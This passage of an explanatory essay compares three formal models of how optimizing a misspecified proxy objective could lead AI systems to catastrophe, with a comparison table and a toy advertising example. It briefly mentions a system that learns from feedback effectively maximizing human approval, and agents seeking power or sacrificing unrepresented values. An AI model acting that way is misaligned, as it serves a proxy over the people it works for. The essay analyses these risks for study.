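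The enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. Real preferences are often related, since anyone who wants to avoid a blackout on Monday also wants to avoid one on Tuesday. An extended theorem therefore assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with equal values within each group and unrelated values between groups. In this version, *p* is the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* can stay just as small, because outcomes similar enough to share a group may all be reachable or all be out of reach.

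But if the agent could reach even one group in half of the possible environments, 1/*p* would be no more than 2. With a threshold of 0.5 and *v* at 0.01, *D* is 2.3 bits, so the theorem would require less than 5 bits. It seems that a capable agent could nearly always reach a group such as "the lights stay on and nobody dies". A defender can answer that this group includes some terrible outcomes, such as a world under permanent surveillance, so its members do not have equal values. The dispute is then about whether people's values divide the future into a few broad groups or a vast number of narrow ones. The theorem takes this division as given.

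The objective is also fixed from the start. Marklund and colleagues say this is clearly not the best approach and that designers should be able to do better by updating the objective. Kovarik and colleagues are less optimistic about updating, because a system that learns continually from human feedback may in effect be maximizing human approval over the long run. Another remedy in the 2026 paper is to limit the agent's optimization. However little the designer communicates, some combination of a proxy and such a limit does better than acting without information, provided some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

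This theorem covers more of the path to catastrophe than its predecessors, since it does not require the agent to seek power. But it does so partly by assuming that most of what an expert optimizer could bring about is bad. The model counts a serious blackout as a catastrophe and does not treat extinction separately. The theorem also leaves out systems whose training is stopped early and whose parameters are fixed before deployment, though developers often build systems this way. Such systems do not explicitly optimize any objective while in use, and Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when they are safe.

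### The three models and the economist's list

The first five rows of the table compare three of the models with the conditions for studying extinction. The last four compare them with what an economist such as Cowen might look for.

| | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Turner and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concerns made of simpler parts | No; attributes are basic | No human concerns | No; each outcome simply has a value |
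| Things to dismantle for resources | Partly, through the common budget | Only if the modeller adds them | No |
| Extinction | Only if an attribute stands for survival | No | No, only low value |
| Ways round restrictions | No | No | Partly; the designer does not know the environment |
| Solvable by experts | Yes, in simple cases | Yes, in small worlds | Yes, in simple cases |
| Several actors | One human and one robot | One agent | One designer and one agent |
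| Human responses | Only if the human can change the proxy | Fixed in advance | None |
| Contracts | Incomplete instructions, no pay | None | None |
| Selection by customers | None | None | None |

Turner and colleagues' theorem could in principle do better, because it applies to any finite Markov decision process, including one with farms, power stations and people in it. But applying it would require checking whether one set of options contains an exact copy of another, which would be impractical in so detailed a world. The people would also still follow fixed rules, whereas an economist would want them to have their own goals and anticipate what the AI will do.

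Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose paper is the closest to economics, compare a proxy objective to an *incomplete contract*, one that doesn't cover every situation because the parties make mistakes or because some terms are hard to enforce or too much trouble to draft. An employer with an incomplete contract can pay by results, sue, or hire someone else next time, but the human in their main theorem can do none of these.

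The result would change if users could leave. Suppose a program divides 10 units of effort between showing advertisements and improving the quality of a website, and its only objective is revenue. If users have nowhere else to go, revenue depends only on the effort put into advertisements, so the program puts none into quality. If the number of users is proportional to quality, revenue is proportional to the product of the two efforts, and the best split is 5 and 5. The program then has a reason to preserve quality even though its objective doesn't include it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the proxy doesn't depend on anything it leaves out. The risk of losing users protects only the kinds of quality they notice, and only while they are free to leave.
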